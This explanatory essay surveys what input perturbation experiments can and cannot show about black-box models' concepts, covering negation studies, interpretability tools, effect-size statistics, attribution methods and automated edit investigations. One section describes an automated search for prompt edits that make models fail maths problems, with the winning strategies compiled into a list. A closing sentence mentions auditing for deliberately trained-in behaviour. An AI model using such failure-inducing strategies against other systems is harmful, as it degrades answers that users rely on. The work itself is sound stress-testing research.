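# What input perturbation experiments can and cannot establish about a black-box model's concepts

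## What does it mean to say that a model has a concept?

In an input perturbation experiment, a researcher deliberately changes a model's input, for example by deleting a word or rewriting an instruction, and records how the output changes. The method suits models that outsiders can query but not inspect, including many of the leading commercial systems. Researchers often conclude from the results that a model has some concept, lacks it, or relies on it. These conclusions can mean quite different things, because one researcher may use "has a concept" to mean only that the model responds correctly to a word, while another may mean that something inside the model stands for what the word means.

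### Language models and kinds of access

Many of these experiments study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a language model's basic training task as predicting the most probable next token, but add that this task reveals little about how a model accomplishes it.

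The model turns input into output through a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads from that list and adds its results to it. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and they change with the input. Training fixes the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer calculates.

A researcher with black-box access to a model can send it inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights or internal activity. Sometimes the output is only text, but some services also return the probability the model assigned to each candidate token. A researcher with white-box access can read and change the weights and internal activity.

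Even seeing a model's probabilities as well as its text can change a conclusion. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared each model's scores for two candidate answers, one correct with the negation and one correct without it. On the negated prompts, the correct answer got the higher score only 45 to 58 per cent of the time, but adding the negation shifted the scores toward that answer in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs. Someone who saw only the preferred answers, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird", might have concluded that the models ignore negation, which the probabilities rule out.

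### Three claims about one word

Suppose a model rates the film review "The film was not good" as negative. When a researcher deletes "not", the rating changes to positive. The researcher could draw at least three conclusions from this, each requiring more evidence than the last.

The most modest claim, a sensitivity claim, is that the model's output depends on a given feature of its input, here the word "not". Two ratings are enough to support it for this one sentence, provided that the deletion changed nothing else of importance. For a broader claim, we need to say which sentences it covers and how often it holds. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with answers to "What is not the capital of Spain?". Of the two closed models it tested, GPT-5.6 Luna changed an originally correct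 answer under negation in 48 per cent of cases on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60 per cent. Both models are therefore sensitive to "not", but far from reliably, because in the remaining cases they repeated the original answer and could give "Madrid" for both questions.

A latent-variable claim is that one inferred quantity predicts a model's outputs across many different inputs, including untested ones. In the film example, the quantity might be how strongly a phrase reverses the praise next to it. The researcher would estimate it from some reviews and then predict the ratings of new ones that contain "hardly" or "fails to". If the model reverses its rating for "not" but ignores "hardly", the latent-variable claim is false, but the sensitivity claim still holds. Decision theorists reason similarly when they infer an agent's degrees of belief from its choices. *Propositional Interpretability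 in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) classes that approach as behavioural because it does not analyse inner mechanisms. The quantity is part of the researcher's description of the model, and even if it predicts outputs well, there may be no single part of the model that corresponds to it.

A representation claim is a claim that an internal state of the model carries certain information and that the model uses this information. For example, in a model that rates reviews, some pattern of activity would encode that a review negates its praise, and later layers would make the rating negative because of that pattern.

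These claims are not ordered so that each one implies those below it. A model could have and use an internal state for "not" but have nothing that covers "hardly". The representation claim would then be true of "not" even though the latent-variable claim about negation in general would be false.

### When an internal state counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of internal activity a "representation". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a stricter philosophical usage, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something and so guide behaviour. The paper also distinguishes the vehicle, the pattern itself, from the content, what the pattern stands for. A researcher could find a pattern that reacts to "not" and still be wrong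 about what it stands for.

Negation makes it easy to misidentify what a state represents. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, the film review "The film was not long, but it was good" is positive because "not" applies to "long" rather than "good". A state that registers only that "not" appears somewhere in the sentence doesn't represent which word it applies to.

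Two philosophers have turned the strict sense into conditions that researchers can test. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. A pattern of activity must bear information about a property of the input, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that together suffice for representation, without insisting that each is necessary. An internal state R represents a feature z if:

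- R carries information about z;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances;
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Both authors understand information in the mathematical sense of mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know R. If half the reviews in a set negate their praise, H(z) is one bit. An internal state that lets us tell whether each review negates its praise removes all the uncertainty and so carries one bit about negation, while a state unrelated to negation carries zero bits.

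Carrying information is a weak requirement, since almost everything correlates with something else. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver who uses the map to navigate exploits the information about streets. Someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk exploits neither kind. The map does not represent the ink, because the driver does nothing that relates to the ink, even if an expert could learn a lot about the ink from the map.

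Harding's test for use is an experiment in which the researcher reduces the information the internal state carries about negation, leaves the state otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the ratings get worse. Leaving everything else unchanged is the hard part, because the same activity can carry information about several properties.

Harding and Yetman disagree about whether representations must explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Harding thinks they must. If a model wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a natural explanation is that it took "waltzes" for a verb, and that explanation makes sense only if an internal state can be wrong. Yetman rejects this condition because an accurate representation can easily lead to failure, and an inaccurate one to success. For example, a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost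 every time, while a driver who never leaves the highways can rely on a map that shows only the highways correctly.

Yetman's cases show that a wrong answer need not come from a wrong representation. Asking when a state would be wrong still helps to determine what it represents. Suppose a model rates the review "The film was not only good but moving" as negative because its "negation" state is active. If the state represents the word "not", it is correct, and the error comes from how later layers use it. If it represents the negation of praise, the state itself is wrong. A researcher has to specify what the state represents before saying whether it is wrong.

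### Concepts as representations and concepts as abilities

Yetman leaves open whether these internal representations are concepts, and philosophers disagree about what concepts are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the default position in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations from which a mind assembles its thoughts. Supporters argue that such parts explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts.

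The main rival here to the representational view identifies concepts with abilities. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett, one of its defenders, argued that an inner symbol explains nothing, because we would still have to ask what gives the symbol its meaning. Daniel Dennett, a critic of the representational view, argued that it may make good sense to say a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its programmers know that no part of it has that content.

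Philosophers disagree about belief along similar lines. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which define belief by the internal representations that make it up, with dispositionalist theories, which define it by its correspondence to behaviour. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes dispositionalist accounts that appeal only to tendencies to behave from those that add tendencies to form further mental states or to have conscious experiences. On accounts with these additions, as on representationalist theories, a record of outputs would not settle whether a model has a belief.

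In the film-review example, the dispositional view makes "the model has the concept of negation" roughly a latent-variable claim, provided that the claim covers enough cases. The model would have to handle "not", "hardly" and "fails to" in new sentences, and also draw the right inferences, for instance that a critic who called the film good disagrees with the review. Animal researchers often use the word "concept" in a similar sense. They often ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* explains. Someone who takes concepts to be mental representations, now the standard view according to the encyclopedia, means a representation claim. Neither side means a sensitivity claim, because a single flipped rating is too little to count as an ability and does not identify an internal state.

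The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the parties to this dispute disagree about what explains thought, so they mostly reject the proposal to treat it as verbal and give each sense of "concept" its own label. Critics of the abilities view object that it explains little about mental processes and that the abilities themselves need explaining. This objection has practical consequences for models, because a researcher who knows only that a model has handled negation in the reviews so far has little basis for predicting where it will stop doing so.

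Enough outputs could in principle establish that a model has a concept in the behavioural sense, but outputs alone cannot establish that it has one in the representational sense, because different internal processes can produce the same outputs.

### Tools for looking inside

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, sort the evidence for claims about machine cognition into three levels: what a model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether that information has a causal effect on what it does. They regard causal evidence as the strongest and also as scarce, partly because it requires the weights. Four tools supply most of the white-box evidence on negation.

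A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a model's internal activity. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is there. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and by the fourth layer it could detect almost perfectly whether a phrase was under negation. A probe cannot show that the model uses this information, and it may be detecting something that merely accompanies the intended feature. Yetman describes probes that seemed to detect whether statements were true, but their accuracy collapsed, in some cases to below chance, when researchers tested them on negated versions of the same statements.

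Activation patching means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. A researcher could run "The film was good", copy its activity at one layer into a run of "The film was not good", and check whether the rating turns positive. If it does, the activity at that layer helps to cause the rating. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found in its patching experiments that the effect came from a small and consistent set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A patch that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret, because another part of the model may do the same job.

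Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity, or subtracting it, to see how behaviour changes. Beckmann and Queloz recount how researchers amplified a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which then named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. In the open model Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negation, phrased as "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", shifted the internal activity in much the same direction from one question to the next. Subtracting that direction brought back the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it also suggests that the direction is only part of how the model handles negation. The test covered only questions on which the model had already negated successfully.

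The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the internal activity of an earlier layer to show which tokens that activity already favours. It cannot show whether later layers use this information, and in early layers it often yields gibberish. Using this tool, Zhou and colleagues found that middle layers favoured "solid" in response to "not gas", and that something similar happened in more than 80 per cent of their examples. They concluded that the models mainly build a meaning for the whole negated phrase, and only secondarily suppress the negated word. Yoon and colleagues, with different questions and mostly different models, gave suppression a larger role. In their account, the model weakens the original answer, such as "Madrid", and promotes a favoured answer from the same category, such as "Paris". The two groups describe how models process "not" differently, even though both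 could read and change everything inside their models.

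## How are inputs perturbed, and how is the effect measured?

A researcher might delete "not" from a film review and check whether the model's rating changes. The result depends on which edit the researcher makes and how they compare the outputs. Researchers edit inputs at three levels, from single characters to whole instructions. They measure the effect as a change in the probability of an output or in how often the model behaves in a certain way.

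### Characters, words and prompts

Character edits add typos, scramble the letters within words or change the spacing. People can easily read "The film was nto good", but a language model may receive different tokens, because a common word such as "not" is usually one token and a misspelling often splits into several. *Genshin* (2024) uses a design that suits such edits. It measured the accuracy of a sentiment classifier or spam filter on the original text, the attacked text, and the attacked text after GPT-3.5 had repaired it. If accuracy falls after the attack and recovers after the repair, the damage to the text probably caused the fall.

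Researchers can perturb text by deleting a word, masking it with a blank marker or substituting another word. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which a classifier rates as positive. Masking "never" turns the rating negative. The same word can look decisive or unimportant depending on the edit, because deleting "never" reverses the meaning of the sentence, while replacing it with "rarely" hardly changes it.

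Prompt edits add, remove or reword an instruction or a fact. To study gender stereotypes, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady built 240 prompts by adding "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to neutral instructions (*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, 2025). Two prompts that differ only in the feature under test, here the stated gender, form a minimal pair. Kang and colleagues changed a fact in the well-known trolley problem so that the runaway trolley was heading away from five people instead of towards them, which left no reason to pull the lever that redirects it. When they asked GPT-4o mini whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, it wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time.

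Changing one part of a prompt's meaning can require changing several words. For example, replacing "man" with "woman" in a prompt about a man and his son also requires changing "his" to "her" (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*). Other side effects, such as a change in prompt length, can be harder to avoid.

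### Effects and sampling error

If a service returns token probabilities, the effect of an edit on some output y is simply a difference:

effect = P(y | edited input) − P(y | original input)

If the service returns only text, the researcher has to run the original and perturbed inputs many times each and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

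Suppose a chatbot agrees to a request in 14 of 30 runs, and in 20 of 30 runs after a researcher adds "please". The rates are 0.47 and 0.67, so the measured effect is 0.20. The standard error tells us roughly how far such a measurement tends to fall from the true value by chance. Using the formulas that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two scores, it is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] ≈ 0.125

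The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.125, or about −0.05 to 0.45. It includes zero, but an increase of 40 percentage points would also fit the data, so these runs do not establish whether "please" makes a difference. With 140 and 200 agreements in 300 runs each, the interval would narrow to about 0.12 to 0.28.

The calculation changes if the 30 runs are 30 different requests, each sent once with "please" and once without. A chatbot will agree to some requests more readily than others, and comparing each request with itself removes that variation. If "please" turned six refusals into agreements and changed nothing else, the standard error would fall to about 0.07 and the interval would run from 0.05 to 0.35. If it turned 13 refusals into agreements and seven agreements into refusals, the totals would still be 14 and 20, but the interval would include zero again. Miller recommends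 paired comparisons wherever they are practical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing questions and averaging over repeated answers lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

Researchers often enlarge their samples by rewording each question, but the paraphrases are not independent observations. If the model handles one badly, it will probably handle the others badly too. Miller found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions rather than paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

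Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, reduces the randomness in its answers but also changes the behaviour under study. For this reason, Miller advises against it unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token. For a yes-or-no question, an edit that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.95 would then have no visible effect, while one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 would reverse the answer. If token probabilities are available and the answer is a single token, the researcher can use them directly and avoid sampling noise.

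Longer answers are harder to compare, because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare whole collections of answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample the same number of answers to the original prompt and to the edited prompt.
2. Score the similarity in meaning of every pair of original answers, and of every pair that combines an original answer with an edited one.
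3. Measure how far the two sets of similarity scores differ. This is the effect size.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a difference that large, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01, so chance alone would rarely produce one. The test detects only differences that the similarity score captures. If the score rated "The film was good" and "The film was not good" as nearly identical, the test could miss a complete reversal in meaning. A low p-value also does not show whether the content of the answers changed or only their tone.

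### Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values

Most inputs contain many words, and researchers often want to know how much each one contributed. The simplest measure is the leave-one-out effect, the change in output when a single word is missing. If v(S) is the model's output when only the words in the set S are present, and N is the set of all the words, then:

leave-one-out effect of word i = v(N) − v(N without i)

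The Shapley value also considers what a word does when other words are missing. It comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine adding the words to an empty input one at a time, in a random order, and noting how much the output changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value of word i is the average of that change over all possible orders. For n words, the formula is:

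φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of words in S. An exact calculation requires the model's output for every possible subset of words, which means more than a million queries for a 20-word input. Most methods therefore sample the subsets.

Both measures can hide how a model combines words. For example, suppose two spam filters respond to the words "prize" and "urgent". Model OR raises the estimated probability of spam from 0.1 to 0.9 when at least one of the words is present, while model AND does so only when both are.

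| | Model OR | Model AND |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output with "prize" only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output with "urgent" only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output with both words | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each word | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In model OR, "prize" contributes 0.8 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.4. In model AND, it contributes nothing if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, so the average is again 0.4. The Shapley values are identical although the models follow different rules. Leave-one-out effects distinguish these two models, but a filter that ignored both words would also produce the zero effect seen in model OR.

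The four outputs at the top of the table are enough to tell the models apart. From them, a researcher can also calculate an interaction, which measures how far the joint effect of the words differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = v(both) − v("prize") − v("urgent") + v(neither)

This is −0.8 in model OR, where the words duplicate each other, and +0.8 in model AND, where each needs the other.

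### A theorem about summary scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what such scores can reveal, which applies to every scoring method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a baseline, a set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley methods, meets both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which requires access to the model's internal calculations.

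The theorem concerns a researcher who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a certain range around its present value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or might not respond to it at all. There are two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously across that range and somewhat beyond it, and the baseline includes values just outside the range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour inside the range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

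Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the scores satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the probability of detecting the response when it exists, and specificity is the probability of not reporting one when it doesn't. Tossing a coin would achieve 0.5 on both, so using the scores is not guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof works because the scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the input in question. One can always adjust that distant behaviour to give the score any chosen value while keeping the model's behaviour near the input fixed. Two models can therefore respond to a feature in opposite ways there and still give it the same score.

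This is a worst-case result, and the scores are reliable for purely linear models. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. The theorem as stated does not cover features with only two values, such as whether a word is present or absent, but the OR and AND filters show that a score can lose essential information in that case too.

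The theorem restricts summary scores but not direct queries. A researcher can still test whether the output changes with a feature by changing the feature and checking the output. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, enough of these queries will give the right answer with a probability as close to 1 as desired. One of their examples tests whether changes of up to 5 per cent in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. By their formula, five queries would detect such a response about 92 per cent of the time if there is only one feature. For ten features at once, they estimate that roughly 20,000 queries are needed.

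### Scoring the words in a prompt

Some recent methods apply these ideas to models that return only text. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) sends the model versions of a prompt with each token removed in turn, along with a random sample of other subsets of the tokens. It compares each response with the response to the full prompt, using a measure of shared vocabulary that gives more weight to distinctive words. A token's score is the average similarity of the responses when it was present minus the average when it was absent. This score resembles a Shapley value but is not exactly one, because it does not weight the subsets by size as the Shapley formula requires.

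Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether it scored them lower than the original words. The average difference was 0.033, compared with 0.019 when a language model rated the words and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores contain no information about which words were inserted, so about half of TokenSHAP's apparent advantage could be an artifact of the test.

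The model's randomness adds another difficulty because Shapley values assume that each subset of words has one fixed output. *llmSHAP* (2025) examined two remedies. Storing the model's first response to each subset and reusing it guarantees that the scores obey the Shapley rules, but that response may be unusual. Averaging several responses to each subset gives more stable scores but requires more queries.

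Amara and colleagues' method, ConceptX, scores only content words such as nouns and verbs. It removes these words or replaces them with neutral alternatives or antonyms, so that the sentence remains grammatical. It can compare the model's new responses with its original answer, a reference text or a single word such as "woman". The single-word comparison lets a researcher look for input words that push the answer towards a particular theme.

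When prompts ended in "You are a woman." or "You are a man.", versions of ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of cases, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10 per cent. This test treats the gender word as the correct answer, although a model might not have relied on it. Amara and colleagues interpret the lower scores for GPT-4o mini as a sign that it is less biased, but the scores alone can't distinguish an unbiased model from a failure of the method. Comparing the answers to the two versions of each prompt would test more directly whether the model relied on the gender word.

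ConceptX ignores function words, so it may give no score to "not", which is a serious drawback for studying negation. In a test on film reviews, Amara and colleagues removed the word that each method ranked highest and used a separate classifier to measure the change in sentiment. The open model Gemma-3-4B seemed to rely on words such as "not" and "without". With this model, removing TokenSHAP's choice changed the sentiment probability by 0.333, compared with 0.297 for the best version of ConceptX. With Mistral-7B, ConceptX did slightly better than TokenSHAP. Asking GPT-4o mini to name the most important word worked better than either method, with a change of 0.417.

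### Searching for combinations of words

Methods that give each word a separate score can misrepresent phrases such as "never fails", where neither word is positive by itself. SPEX, Kang and colleagues' method, looks for combinations that matter in inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. Testing every combination is impossible, since even 100 words contain about 75 million groups of five. SPEX assumes only a few combinations have much influence. It masks many words at once, choosing the masks so that each important combination leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. The technique comes from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals.

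SPEX needs a numerical score for each query, usually calculated from the model's output probabilities. It returns a short list of influential combinations and a formula that predicts the output for any set of masked words. Kang and colleagues tested these predictions on 10,000 random masks per input. For long inputs, the formula reproduced the outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that score words separately. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three matched the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. However, a random mask typically hides about half of the input, so accurate predictions for masked text do not guarantee accuracy for ordinary edits.

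For the altered trolley puzzle, SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed GPT-4o mini towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the familiar version of the puzzle too closely. The combination fits that explanation, but telling the same story without a trolley or a lever would test it better.

The number of queries is a major obstacle, as SPEX needs about 20,000 for an input of 100 words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed in *ProxySPEX* that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Their method uses this pattern to train a set of decision trees that imitate the model, then extracts the important combinations from the trees. It was about as accurate as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries.

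### Editing concepts instead of words

The method of Kalibhat and colleagues starts from a goal, such as making a model answer maths problems incorrectly. A language model proposes atomic concept edits, each of which adds, removes or replaces one idea in the prompt. The model under study answers the edited prompt, and an automatic grader decides whether the edit achieved the goal. A language model then uses the results of many trials to write a "constitution", a list of strategies that tend to work and strategies that don't.

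Kalibhat and colleagues tested these lists in two main ways. First, they measured whether a language model could use the list to predict which edits would succeed. For maths, the final lists allowed 67 to 78 per cent accuracy on examples roughly balanced between success and failure, so they captured a real pattern but missed a good deal. Second, they measured whether the list helped to find successful edits within four steps. On maths problems, the success rate rose from 13 to 62 per cent for GPT-5 and from 10 to 87 per cent for o4-mini. The researchers describe the average improvement across all models and tasks as "1.86 times", but their figures show an average increase of 186 per cent, so the rate nearly tripled.

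They also use the lists to compare models. Adding irrelevant variables appeared to confuse GPT-5 but not o4-mini or the Gemini 2.5 models. Because the lists predict success in maths imperfectly, this is still a hypothesis, which could be tested by adding the same variables to the same problems for every model. The results also depend on the quality of the grader. A computer algebra program worked out the correct answers for maths, but another AI model judged whether generated images matched their prompts, so an apparent weakness of an image generator could be an error by the judge.

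### Describing what an image classifier responds to

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that reveal only the probability of each class. The method creates new images rather than editing existing ones. It writes a short description, has an image generator draw it, and records the probability the classifier gives a chosen class. Language models then revise the description to increase that probability, for up to 1,000 rounds. The method also tests individual words from successful descriptions and returns a ranked list of the words whose pictures the classifier most strongly associates with the class.

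Some associations in the lists were suspicious. One classifier assigned pictures to the class "snorkel" because of water, waves or marine animals, and another recognised a "space bar" in scenes of people typing even when the key was not visible. The image generator complicates such findings because it may add things that were not in the description. A picture generated from the word "sled" may also contain snow and dogs, and the classifier could be responding to those.

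Carnemolla and colleagues scored the words by their similarity to the official class names. Random words scored 0.03, while UNBOX scored 0.64 for one classifier and 0.49 for another. CLIPDissect, which has access to the classifier's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 and 0.27. But similarity to the official name is an awkward measure of success. If a classifier recognises snorkels by the water around them, "water" accurately describes its behaviour but matches the name poorly.

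A more practical test used Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures whose backgrounds often indicate the type of bird. UNBOX identified "water" and "branch" as misleading cues. After retraining using these descriptions, accuracy on the most difficult group of pictures was 88.6 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent after ordinary training. UNBOX needed only black-box access to find the cues, but the retraining required the training images. The method works less well when a classifier depends on textures or shapes that are hard to describe in words. For the class "howler monkey", where many of the training images show dense foliage, the search did not settle on a good description.

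## What can these experiments establish?

Editing a model's input is a true experiment, like a medical trial. A trial assigns patients at random to a drug or a placebo, so the two groups differ only in their treatment and by chance. A researcher studying a model can match the two groups more closely, because every run can start from the same weights and an empty conversation. The researcher sends the original and edited prompts many times each, in random order in case the service changes during the test. Any difference in the outputs beyond sampling error then comes from the edit, whatever happens inside the model.

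Input perturbation experiments can show that the tested model is sensitive to an edit as a whole, on the prompts and settings used, but they don't show which part of the edit mattered.

An edit can also refute a hypothesis that predicts a different result. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked the open model Gemma 3 27B what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch. The user named no channel, but the model looked up "xqc", a famous streamer. The model might have picked a celebrity, but the name also appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed that setting to "testchannel_abc123", the model stopped looking up xqc. If it had been choosing a celebrity regardless of the setting, the lookups would have continued. Fame could still have contributed, for example by making the model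 more likely to copy that default. Researchers could test this by checking how often the model copies an obscure name from the same place.

### Explaining behaviour in ordinary conversations

The Twitch case comes from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that Karvonen and colleagues built to run such experiments automatically. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The system sends a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
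2. **Screen.** An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator tries 5 to 15 edits of the prompt and collects new responses to each version. Another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.
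4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour after seeing the results.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script's randomNum(max, min) function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

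A drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so Gemma's description of the function depends on the parameter names. Not every change of names removes the error, though. It persisted when the investigator used "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, but not with "multiplier" and "offset". Under the yes-or-no question, a response that gives no range at all also counts as free of the error. So the mistake nearly disappeared, but Gemma may not have worked out the range correctly.

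Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than the investigator's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turned the measurements into a prediction test, in which each item claims that a certain edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the test leaves out everything in between. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying. An edit in a false claim may still have had an effect, because with 30 responses to each version and rates near one half, a measured change of 15 points is compatible with a true change of almost 40.

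The researchers then used language models to filter the claims in three ways:

- They kept only claims with a concrete explanation. They excluded vague ones, for instance that some mixture of story elements leads the model to a particular character name.
- They had another agent carry out each edit afresh from a short description, and dropped the claim if the result did not recur.
- They removed confounded edits, which changed more than one thing at once. Sometimes the investigator had tested several factors together, and sometimes an edit to a long prompt had introduced other changes by accident.

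Each of the last two filters removed roughly a tenth of the remaining claims. For Gemma, the number of claims fell from 4,433 to 1,294, mainly because of the first filter and the balancing of true and false claims. The surviving cases have clear, repeatable causes, so they do not show how much of a model's behaviour such edits can explain.

The results carry over to new conversations to some extent. Karvonen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour. It could then predict the effects of edits in conversations it had not seen, about as well as the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In a separate comparison, Llama-3.1-8B learned from claims about Qwen3-8B and predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The training therefore seems to have taught regularities that another model can learn from behaviour alone.

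### Comparison with tools that read internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues also asked whether reading a model's internal activity helps predict the effect of an edit. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also call one of three tools up to five times. The first tool, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes the activity at a chosen token in words, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks it down into components with short labels.

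Each score below is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim about Gemma above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
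| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions clearly worse. The tools did not help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. In the Twitch case, its output described the activity at "xqc" as relating to famous streamers. This led the predictor to lower its probability from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would matter, although the change removed the behaviour entirely.

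This result is limited to predictors that could read the model's internal activity but not change it. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering, which change that activity, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict. They also did not test tools that analyse the weights or trace circuits, the groups of components that carry out a computation. They note that similar tools have helped in auditing games, where investigators search for behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

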